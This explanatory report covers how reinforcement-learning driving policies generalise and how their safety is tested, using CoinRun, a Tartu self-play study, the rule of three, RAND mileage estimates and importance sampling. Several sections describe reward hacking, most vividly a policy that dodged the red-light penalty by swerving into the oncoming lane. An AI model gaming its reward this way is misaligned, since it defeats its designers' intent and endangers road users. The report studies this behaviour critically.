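A policy might run that red light because of a mistake in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The designers may have rewarded the wrong thing, or the simulator may contain a gap that lets the policy skip the difficult part of the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition in which a reward is hackable if optimising it can reduce the reward the designers really cared about, and adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

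A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a new environment, the policy still acts capably but earns little reward, because it pursues a proxy goal that happened to coincide with the reward during training.

One can tell reward hacking from a misgeneralised goal by how much training reward the bad behaviour would earn. Reward hacking scores highly on the reward as written, while pursuing a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. If the reward penalises every crossing on red and the car still drives through an empty junction on red, it loses reward, so the fault lies in what it learned. If the car finds a way through that the penalty doesn't cover, the fault lies in the reward or the simulator. Rewriting the reward can stop reward hacking, but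 it can't help when the reward was already right and the training situations were too similar.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained policies with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The policies still got through the levels competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end.

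In training, running to the right had always led to the coin. When the researchers also let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level, it did so all 114 times it got there and kept going right, so it had not been heading for the wall either. In another game, they trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although the training reward had given it no reason to prefer colour over shape.

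A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard policy still got the coin in about 59 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The researchers thought the difference might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Varying the coin's position prevented the failure in CoinRun, where a great deal of variation in level layout had not. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the policies became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere in a test level.

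In a hypothetical driving version with red lights, the reward correctly penalises crossing on red, but every simulated junction is busy, so the policy learns to stop for crossing traffic. In a quiet suburb, it then drives smoothly through red lights, in the correct lane and at the correct speed. If the CoinRun result carries over to driving, including a small share of empty junctions in training would largely fix this. But the developer would first have to notice that red lights and crossing traffic always occurred together in training, which is easy for a red light and much harder for an event that nobody has thought of.

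### Not knowing which world it is in

The CoinRun policies failed because the test levels differed systematically from the training levels. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a policy can go wrong even when the new situations come from the same source as the old ones. A limited set of training situations is compatible with many different worlds, and the policy doesn't have enough information to identify which one it is in. Standard RL ignores this uncertainty and looks for the best behaviour in the training situations. Because the policy can learn every detail of those situations, training does little to preserve behaviour that would help in unfamiliar ones.

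Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, it learns to read every map perfectly, so it learns through RL to use the map and stop looking through the windows. If it can read fewer than 95 per cent of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would work better.

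The same thing can happen on a road. Suppose a barrier blocks the middle of the carriageway and a temporary sign shows which side is open. The policy memorized all the signs in training, but this one is new. Based on the information it has, the open side is equally likely to be the left or the right.

| Action | Reward if left is open | Reward if right is open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
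| Pass on the right | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Creep forward, look, then pass | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

(The rewards for passing and stopping follow one of Ghosh and colleagues' proofs. The road and the option of creeping forward are invented.)

During training the policy read every sign correctly, so driving straight past on the correct side earned 1 each time and creeping forward earned 0.8. RL therefore favoured driving straight past. At the new sign, creeping forward is clearly the best choice, even though it is not the best action in either world. If the policy reads unfamiliar signs correctly with probability p, acting on its reading is worth p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which beats creeping forward only if p is above about 93 per cent. The same trade-off applies to slowing down beside a parked truck, which slightly reduces the reward in every situation the policy already interprets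 correctly.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument on pictures of clothing. A policy had to keep guessing what a picture showed until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. When a standard RL policy trained on 10,000 pictures guessed wrong on a new one, it repeated that guess until time ran out. An agent that tried the remaining labels instead did much better on new pictures, although the two performed equally well on the training set.

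Their proposed remedy trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels in each of four video games, it beat PPO on new levels in three and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from.

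These are simple games, and the problem shrinks as training becomes more varied. Ghosh and colleagues accept that the robot could learn to read any map after enough zoos, and Li and colleagues closed the gap between training and test roads in MetaDrive by adding more roads. But a policy has few examples of rare events to learn from, so the argument applies most strongly to them. Ghosh and colleagues also show that the best policy in an uncertain world generally needs memory, because what has happened so far helps it infer which world it is in. Gigaflow's policy has no memory, so if a nearby driver swerved five seconds ago and is now driving straight, it can't take the swerve into account.

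### Self-play on the streets of Tartu

The University of Tartu study *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026) gives several examples of a driving policy that learned a different rule from the one its designers wanted. Laur Sisask and colleagues set out to build a system like Gigaflow that they could eventually put on the road in Tartu, Estonia. They trained it on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. In each episode, 32 vehicles started in a square 200 metres across, among parked cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

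They trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, roughly a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it responded only to the current moment. The other used a simpler design called Deep Sets, with a memory added. Both trained with PPO and reward conditioning for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. In that time, the Deep Sets policy collected 630 years of driving experience, while the slower Transformer collected 57 years.

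The table shows their results in CARLA. For the Transformer, it also gives the share of the route completed and the infraction factor used to calculate its scores. Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99 on the same three sets of routes.

| CARLA routes | Deep Sets score | Transformer score | Transformer, share completed | Transformer, infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test routes | 30 | 29 | 84% | 0.41 |
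| LAV | 27 | 17 | 80% | 0.34 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 67% | 0.44 |

The Transformer completed most of the distance and hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Its scores were so low mainly because it kept breaking traffic rules.

In Waymax, the same Transformer policy scored 96.4 out of 100. Neither that score nor nuPlan's accounts for red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that running a red light can be an advantage in nuPlan, because it strongly rewards progress and penalises hard braking. A high score on either benchmark is therefore not evidence that a policy obeys traffic lights.

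### A way round the red light

Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction, but the training simulator did not count it. These cases are weak evidence of whether the policy had learned to stop for a red light.

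In the other 16 per cent, or about 18 violations, the policy steered into the oncoming lane and entered the junction without a red-light penalty. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and it penalises a car only for touching the line while it is red, so the policy avoided the penalty by driving past the end of the line.

The published reward could favor this behavior. With the settings used in the test, touching a red line carries a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for four waypoints. Driving the wrong way carries a penalty of up to 0.25 per second, assuming that the simulator compares the car's direction with the lane it is in. A detour of less than four seconds therefore loses less reward than driving straight over the line. Raising the red-light penalty would increase the detour's advantage.

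Whether the detour also beats waiting for green depends on how heavily training discounts later rewards. This matters because a badly trained policy can look just like one that is exploiting its reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which an agent kept ending up in a pit. The designers first took this for reward hacking, then calculated the best possible behaviour under the reward and found that the agent had learned badly. Jumping in became the best strategy only when they raised the reward for the pit above a certain threshold. Sisask and colleagues call the Tartu detour reward hacking, and the gap beside the line makes that very likely. But they judged it from recordings, and a car pulling out to pass a stopped queue could look much the same.

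*AI Finds A Way* describes two kinds of reward hacking, one that exploits a flaw in the reward and one that exploits a flaw in the simulator. The detour also falls between these two kinds. The Tartu team could change the simulator by extending the line across the whole road, but they propose changing the reward instead, with a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red.

### Stop lines and crosswalks

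The policy's behaviour at stop lines is a clearer case of a missing reward. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so Sisask and colleagues treated all of them as yield signs and gave no penalty for driving over the line. They hoped that self-play would teach the cars to give way.

In 63 test encounters, a car on a main road met a car on a side road with a stop line, and the two would have collided if neither had changed speed. There were no collisions, which would count as a perfect result on most benchmarks. But in 59 per cent of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way, even though the stop line requires the car on the side road to do so.

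The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran the same encounters again. The outcome changed in only one of the 63, where the car on the side road now gave way when it hadn't before. So the policy negotiated these junctions safely without using the stop line. It probably relied on speeds and distances, though the test can't show which. As with the parked van, this works when all the cars run the same policy, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

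The policy had mixed results at crosswalks. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, it stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across on a fixed path, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind them in 71 per cent and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85 per cent. This is generous because a real pedestrian might hesitate or turn back. The policy was not rewarded for giving way to pedestrians, so even 39 per cent is more than one might expect, but it is far from dependable.

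Self-play taught some conventions well. In 128 scenarios where the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it turned from the wrong lane only once. Self-play probably taught lane choice better than stopping at lines because being in the correct lane helps a car reach its waypoint and avoid others, while stopping at a line helps with neither when the road is clear.

### Causes shown and causes suggested

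Sisask and colleagues established some of the causes directly. The reward contained no penalty at stop lines, and the red lines did not cover the oncoming lane. Because the hidden-line test changed only one thing, it shows that the line made almost no difference in those encounters. In early experiments, the policies made no real progress in CARLA until training randomly varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the policy that information. That fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument, because a policy without that information has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range of responses.

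The researchers offer two other explanations as hypotheses. They suggest that the policy ran CARLA's stop signs because it had no reward for stopping. This is plausible, since in 62 per cent of the 117 violations they watched, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to. In 14 per cent, running the sign created a dangerous situation. They also suggest that the policy got stuck in tight turns because it had never trained on CARLA's maps. They did not train a version with a stop-sign penalty or on CARLA's maps, so they have not tested either explanation.

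None of the failures is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. The detour round the red line avoided the red-light penalty, probably in exchange for a smaller penalty for driving the wrong way. Ignoring the stop lines carried no penalty, and getting stuck in a turn shows a lack of skill.

### Why the study doesn't refute Gigaflow

Gigaflow and the Tartu policies differed in too many ways for the Tartu scores to prove that self-play works only when Gigaflow's developers use it. Gigaflow trained on distorted versions of CARLA's own maps, while the Tartu policies had no training on CARLA roads. Gigaflow's network was also ten times larger, and it trained on 9,500 years of driving experience, 15 times as much as the Deep Sets policy and about 170 times as much as the Transformer.

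The rewards also differed, though it is hard to say by how much. The main text of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but in the appendix's detailed description, crossing a stop line is penalised only when the light is red. If Gigaflow did have a stop-sign penalty, that alone could explain much of its better record at stop signs.

It is more puzzling that Gigaflow committed almost no red-light violations, since Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled traffic lights in much the same way as they did. Short red lights can't explain the difference. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training so that drivers with a strong penalty for running one would never gain by doing so, but Sisask and colleagues' lights also changed at least every ten seconds. Gigaflow's stop lines may have left no room to drive round them,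 or longer training may have taught its policy that the oncoming lane was too dangerous.

The Tartu study shows that self-play with reward conditioning doesn't reliably produce lawful driving by itself, so anyone who adopts the method has to check each traffic rule separately.

### Would richer rewards and more training fix these faults?

Supporters of self-play can argue that these are early problems of a small system and would lessen with scale. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that many complex skills appeared only after 100 billion to a trillion steps. At Gigaflow's step length, 100 billion steps is about 950 years of driving, more than either Tartu policy had in training. Sisask and colleagues suggest longer training and larger networks as one way forward, although a larger network made little difference in their preliminary experiments.

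More training would probably help with tight turns and collisions, but it is unlikely to help with the stop lines, because the policy gains nothing by stopping on a clear road. It could make the red-light problem worse, since a better-trained policy might find the gap more often. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related point about goal misgeneralisation. If a policy plans towards the wrong goal, improving its predictions of the world makes it pursue that goal more competently, so steps that normally improve generalisation may do nothing or do harm.

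Richer rewards are the more promising response. Besides their proposed fix for red lights, Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross. But some rules are hard to write down. The team has not yet found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way at a stop line, and suggests learning such behaviour from human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did. Another option is to let people correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy on a hand-written reward, has people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and then changes the reward only where it was too high. People could immediately spot the detour into the oncoming lane, but only if it appeared in the drives they were shown.

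There is little systematic evidence on how much improving the rewards would help. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, criticizes experiments for usually comparing only a few hand-made rewards. A newer self-play system, *SHRED* (2026), gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards, which would at least allow a crosswalk test with pedestrians who react to the car.

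The Tartu team could test both replies by training four policies with the same map and network. Two would use the original reward and two the repaired one, and one policy in each pair would train ten times longer. Scale would explain the improvement if longer training under the original reward ended the detours and made the cars respond to stop lines, but not if only the repaired reward did so.

The tests should also separate cues that usually go together, for example by pairing a red light with an empty junction and a green light with a car crossing illegally. The repaired reward should leave out one rule, such as giving way at crosswalks. If the policies got better at crosswalks anyway, they would have learned something broader than the rules their designers wrote down. On Sisask and colleagues' hardware, the shorter runs would take eight to ten days each and the longer ones about three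 months.

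## How much testing would a high-stakes claim need?

Pairing a red light with an empty junction checks one suspicion about one rule. To claim that a policy is safe overall, a developer has to estimate how often it fails across everything it will meet and how much harm each failure does. Its risk is a sum over types of situation:

risk = sum of (frequency × probability of failure × harm)

Frequency is how often the type comes up, here per million kilometres. In the following invented example, one unit of harm is a dented bumper.

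| Situation | Encounters per million km | Chance of a crash in each | Harm per crash | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following and turning | 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Busy junctions and merges | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Pedestrian from behind a truck | 2 | 1 in 10 | 500 | 100 |
| All situations | | | | 112 |

This policy crashes 7.2 times per million kilometres, and only 0.2 of those crashes involve the pedestrian. The pedestrian crashes are less than 3 per cent of the total but 89 per cent of the risk. Eliminating all the other crashes would cut the crash count by 97 per cent but the risk by only 11 per cent. These shares of the risk depend on the harm assigned to an injury. If it were 50 instead of 500, the pedestrian crashes would still account for 45 per cent of the risk.

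### The rule of three

A test without failures doesn't prove that the probability of failure is zero. Suppose a policy fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

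p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Gigaflow's developers judged their policy to be at fault in none of its 15 collisions across 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the at-fault collision rate at 3/1,118, or 0.27 per cent, so the result is compatible with one at-fault crash in about 370 scenes. Counting all 15 collisions against the policy raises the upper bound to about 2.1 per cent, nearly eight times as high.

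In Waymax, the developers blamed the policy for five collisions in 44,097 scenes. With five failures, the 3 in the formula becomes about 10.5, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.024 per cent, or one scene in 4,200.

That figure depends heavily on the developers' judgement. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also list a Waymax collision rate of 0.61 per cent for the recorded human drivers. Yet Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, note that the human recordings in this dataset rarely or never involve a collision. Most of the 0.61 per cent must therefore be false alarms, which are about 25 times as common as the failures that the upper bound allows. To measure such a low rate with this simulator, someone has to watch the reported crashes and decide which ones count.

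### From scenes to kilometres

Failure rates per scene look small partly because the scenes are short. The 44,097 Waymax scenes total only 98 hours of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say such scenes are under 100 metres long, so the whole test covered less than 4,410 kilometres. Five crashes in that distance is at best one per 880 kilometres, or one per 420 kilometres at the upper bound of the crash rate.

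The cited figures are a US average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash and as few as 24,800 kilometres per crash in San Francisco.

The police never hear of many minor crashes, and the policy may not have been solely to blame for its five crashes, so the comparison doesn't show that it drives hundreds of times worse than a person. The test was too short to support a claim of human-level safety, whatever its result. By the rule of three, showing that the policy matches even the San Francisco figure would take 74,400 kilometres without an at-fault crash, 17 times the distance it drove. For the national figure, it would take 2.5 million kilometres.

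Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained vehicles by self-play and tested them on 10,000 new Waymo scenes of nine seconds each. On average, 0.44 per cent of the vehicles in a scene collided, against 0.38 per cent in training scenes. The gap is tiny, and the researchers reasonably call these vehicles reliable as simulated traffic for testing other systems. By the same conversion, however, each vehicle would collide at least once every 34 minutes or so of driving. The researchers also say that RL driving agents remain far below the human standard.

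### The RAND calculation

The best-known version of this argument concerns real roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They started from US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives their results.

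| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate similar to the human one, measured to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes far more miles because it requires about 96 deaths. The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. If the vehicles were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

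Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. A larger fleet would shorten the time but not the distance. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

Their calculation is optimistic because it treats the human death rate as known and fixed, although the rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. It is also demanding, because a regulator might accept evidence that the cars are not much worse than people, which would take less driving if the cars were in fact better. Software updates add another difficulty, since the miles driven by an old version count towards a new one only if one assumes the update made nothing worse.

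Distance is hardly a constraint in a simulator. Gigaflow's policy drove more than three times the 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) in training, and simulating 275 million miles would cost about $2,200 at the price its developers quote. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the alternatives to road testing. It is harder to make the simulated driving include the situations that kill people, in realistic proportions.

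### What a clean record leaves out

These bounds apply only to the mix of situations in the sample. If a type of situation never came up in the test, the policy could fail every time it occurs without changing the test result. In the invented example at the start, a pedestrian emerges from behind a truck twice per million kilometres. A test of 4,410 kilometres would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including one such event.

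Showing that the policy hits fewer than 1 per cent of these pedestrians would take 300 encounters without a collision. It would take 150 million kilometres of ordinary driving to produce that many encounters. A simulator could stage them in an afternoon, but the rule of three applies only if they are independent. Repeating one scene 300 times, with the truck moved by a metre each time, would produce much weaker evidence than testing the policy on 300 different streets.

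Staging encounters also requires somebody to have thought of them. The frequency of unforeseen types can be estimated with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total events observed

Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into types, and 120 of the types occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is then about 120/10,000, or 1.2 per cent. This is because if we removed one event at random from the log, its type would be missing from the rest only if it had occurred once, which is true of 120 events in 10,000. If the fleet logs 50 unusual events a day, it will meet a new type about every 40 hours.

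The estimate provides a check on Olson's argument that developers will keep finding new rare situations. Suppose the log grows to 100,000 events and 700 types have occurred exactly once. The chance of a new type would have fallen only to 0.7 per cent after ten times as much driving, which would support Olson. A fall to 0.01 per cent would suggest that the catalogue was nearly complete for those roads.

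The result depends on how finely the developer sorts events. If "pedestrian from behind a truck" and "pedestrian from behind a bus" are separate types, more types will have occurred only once. The estimate also assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the log, so a log from Phoenix is of little use for predicting a first winter in Boston. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new event will be.

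### The curse of rarity

Rare events cause trouble in training for much the same reason as in testing. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) say that most data contain almost no information about dangerous events, because these events are extremely rare and can involve a huge number of variables, such as the weather, the road and the behaviour of everyone nearby. They call this the curse of rarity. They add that people in the field talk loosely about a "long tail" of unusual events, but that the exact shape of the distribution doesn't matter.

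Each PPO update in Gigaflow's training used a batch of 256,000 steps. If a hidden pedestrian appeared once in a million steps, about three batches in four would not include one.

The ordinary steps also add noise. Liu and Feng consider a case in which ordinary events push the network's parameters in random directions that cancel out on average, so only the critical events carry a useful signal. They compare an update based on all the samples in a batch with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero. Both are correct on average. But if individual samples of both kinds push about equally hard, then:

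variance using all samples ≥ (1 / probability of a critical event) × variance using critical samples only

If one sample in a million is critical, using all the samples makes the variance of the update at least a million times larger than using only the critical ones. Averaging out that noise would take about a million times as much data. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for rebalancing image data can handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the imbalance in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to 1.

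Assuming that ordinary events cancel out is a strong assumption. It suits Liu and Feng's main task, training simulated vehicles to attack a car under test, because an attacker learns nothing from moments when no attack is possible. It suits a driving policy less well, because the policy needs to learn from trucks with nobody behind them that pausing loses a little time. If training dropped those samples, the policy would learn that every truck hides a pedestrian, and it would stop at all of them. Gigaflow's filter avoids this particular mistake by discarding steps that went as expected, whether or not they were dangerous.

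The problem also gets worse as the policy improves. A policy that learns to slow down early has fewer near-misses to learn from, and its testers have fewer failures to count. Kalra and Paddock similarly point out that the safest vehicles take the longest to assess in road tests.

Liu and Feng suggest three responses, which can be combined. Developers can make better use of rare-event data, build models that reason about situations they haven't seen, or make dangerous situations less common. For example, a roadside sensor that covers the area behind the truck would let the car slow down before the pedestrian appeared. Reasoning models look less promising given how often the Alpamayo models failed to act on their own warnings.

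### Making rare events common and correcting for it

A tester can make dangerous events much more frequent than they are on the road and then correct the result. This is importance sampling. Each simulated drive counts with a weight:

weight = probability of the drive in real traffic / probability of the drive in the test

Suppose a pedestrian steps out at one truck in 10,000, and the policy hits one in ten of them. The true crash rate is then one per 100,000 trucks. Measuring it to within 20 per cent takes about 96 crashes, so the policy would have to pass 9.6 million trucks. If the tester makes a pedestrian step out at every second truck, the policy crashes at one truck in 20 and needs to pass only about 1,900 trucks. The tester then gives each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, which is the true frequency of pedestrians stepping out divided by the frequency in the test. Multiplying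 the test's crash rate of 0.05 by that weight gives one per 100,000 again, with 5,000 times fewer trials.

The weights also distinguish this kind of test from the attacks in ADV-0. ADV-0 makes dangerous traffic more likely too, but the crash rates it reports under attack are unweighted. Those rates are useful for comparing policies, but they do not estimate how often any of the policies would crash on the road.

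Importance sampling gets harder in scenes with many vehicles and many decisions, because each drive's weight is the product of one factor per altered decision. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. After 100 altered decisions, a few drives have very large weights and most have very small ones, so 1,000 drives provide about as much information as 20 unweighted drives. After 200, they provide less than one unweighted drive would. Liu and Feng report that this problem has limited many methods to short scenes with few moving objects.

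Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced the problem by using RL to train the traffic around the tested car. The simulated vehicles behave like ordinary drivers most of the time and attack only at critical moments, so few decisions need a correction. In a method they call dense RL, the researchers trained these vehicles by removing the uncritical moments from each drive and joining the critical ones together. This setup suits Liu and Feng's proof, because the network learns when and how to attack from the critical moments and has little to learn from the uncritical ones.

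The researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated vehicles. They report that the method made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. The University of Michigan (2023), where the project was based, says it was thousands of times faster. A similar speedup would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles to between 88,000 and 8.8 million miles. It might not apply to their estimate, since deaths are much rarer than crashes and harder to simulate.

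Feng and colleagues say that the method speeds up testing without biasing the result. The result is unbiased relative to their model of normal traffic, which they built from recorded driving. This model supplies the numerator of the weight applied to each test. If pedestrians really step out at one truck in 2,000 and the model's rate is one in 10,000, the true rate of the resulting crashes is five times the estimate. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. Liu and Feng themselves warn that errors in simulated behaviour can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate a car's safety.

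The source of the traffic data therefore matters. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), an announcement from the transport research centre that helped fund the work, says that the data behind simulations at Mcity, the university's test facility, come from junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, where sensors record the speed and direction of cars and pedestrians. These data are good evidence of how people behave at those junctions, but much weaker evidence of how often someone steps into the road between junctions in another city. An event with zero probability in the model will never appear in the test.

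### Limiting the worst outcomes

Even with accurate frequencies, a policy trained to maximise its average reward may accept a rare disaster. In the truck example from the CARLA study by Hu and colleagues, driving on when the road was clear was worth about 5.9 points, pausing for four seconds first was worth about 5.5, and an immediate collision was worth −10. Suppose one truck in 1,000 hides a pedestrian, and pausing always prevents the collision. Driving on is then worth about 5.88 points on average, still more than pausing, so the policy drives on.

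An alternative is to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent. For a policy that drives on, the worst 1 per cent of 1,000 passes are one collision and nine clear passes.

| Outcomes that count | Driving on | Pausing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.88 | 5.5 | Driving on |
| Worst 10 per cent | 5.74 | 5.5 | Driving on |
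| Worst 1 per cent | 4.31 | 5.5 | Pausing |

The choice changes when CVaR covers roughly the worst 4 per cent of outcomes or less. CVaR is the ordinary average when it covers all outcomes, and it approaches the worst outcome as the share it covers shrinks towards zero.

Training a policy to limit its worst outcomes still faces the curse of rarity. If only one truck in 100,000 hid a pedestrian, the measure would have to cover the worst 0.04 per cent of outcomes or less before pausing scored better than driving on. A batch of 10,000 passes would contain only four such outcomes, and nine batches in ten would contain no pedestrian, so driving on would usually appear perfectly safe. Raising the collision penalty has the same weakness. With one pedestrian per 1,000 trucks, a penalty of about 400 points instead of 10 would make pausing the better choice on average, but the policy would still learn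 this only from the rare batches that contained a collision.

Caution also causes delay. If there is a pedestrian behind one truck in 1,000, pausing at every truck adds 67 minutes of waiting for each collision prevented, which most people would consider worthwhile. If there is one behind every 100,000, it adds 111 hours, spread over many passengers and the drivers stuck behind them. Stopping in a moving lane can also cause rear-end collisions, which belong in the risk calculation. Slowing down instead of stopping might prevent most of the harm with much less delay.

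*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* provides some experimental evidence of the trade-off. It reports that PlanTF and SMART gave more priority to safety after adversarial training and lost some efficiency. Under attack, however, PlanTF's average route completion rose from 62.8 to 67.4 per cent and SMART's from 58.7 to 63.1 per cent, presumably because both crashed less often.

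## What do real roads add that simulated tests leave out?

A risk estimate can only include failures that the test can produce. Most of the simulators described so far give the policy a correct list of nearby road users and an accurate map. A real car has to build that list itself from cameras, radar and laser scans. Several failures of deployed robotaxis in 2026 involved something missing from the list, or information that such lists don't contain.

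### What an object-level test takes for granted

Perception software sometimes fails to report an object. Developers can imitate this in a simulator by deleting objects at random, but this is too mild a test because real misses come in runs. Whatever caused the first miss, such as low sun or a passing van, is usually still there in the next frame. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 20, at ten frames a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row, a half-second gap, would be about one in 3.2 million, too rare to matter much. On a real street, such gaps are more likely. Xiaomi's engineers trained their policy partly on recorded output from their cars' own perception system, which should preserve these runs of errors.

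Turning a camera image into a brake command also takes time. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 4.2 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds (an illustrative figure). If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and would have stopped just short of a pedestrian without the delay, it will instead hit them at about 27 kilometres an hour. A policy trained without the delay will start braking too late.

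Roads change after they are mapped. The object-level policies that moved successfully to new cities had an accurate map of each one, but a road crew can close a lane in minutes. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai describes the company's detailed maps as an additional input alongside the sensors. He argues that they free the onboard computer to focus on what is new, such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign.

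People directing traffic are the hardest of these to add to an object-level simulator. Gigaflow represents a person by position, speed and a few similar measurements. A police officer holding up a palm and an officer waving traffic through would give the policy the same input, so no amount of training could teach it to tell them apart.

### From a hidden officer to a collision

The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes a May 2026 collision involving a Waymo robotaxi at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car correctly recognised the signal to stop and waited at the line, but vehicles crossing the junction then blocked its view of the officer. Once the way ahead looked empty, the car set off, although the officer had not waved it on, and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.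 Waymo found that its system did not fully maintain an officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight.

Waymo's software made a kind of mistake that a much simpler policy can illustrate. Suppose the policy's observation includes an entry for an officer's instruction, which can be "stop", "go" or "none". While the officer is visible, the entry is "stop" and the policy waits. When a bus passes in front of the officer, the entry changes to "none", the same as at a junction with no officer. If the policy responds only to the present moment, it then goes when the way looks clear, as it would at any ordinary junction.

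A policy with memory could learn to keep waiting, but only if its training included officers who disappear from view and penalized moving off before they give permission. nuPlan and BehaviorBench could not have exposed the fault. They have no hand signals, and they give the policy the positions of hidden vehicles, so the policy would have known about the one the robotaxi hit.

### Trials on real vehicles

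A trial on a real vehicle tests the whole system together, from sensors to brakes. SAGE-RL's slow indoor robot and Xiaomi's demonstration on a crowded urban road show that RL policies can control real machines. Neither measures how often a person would have to take over a full-size car during a rare event. Readers need to know the vehicle, site, speed, distance and how often a person intervened to judge that.

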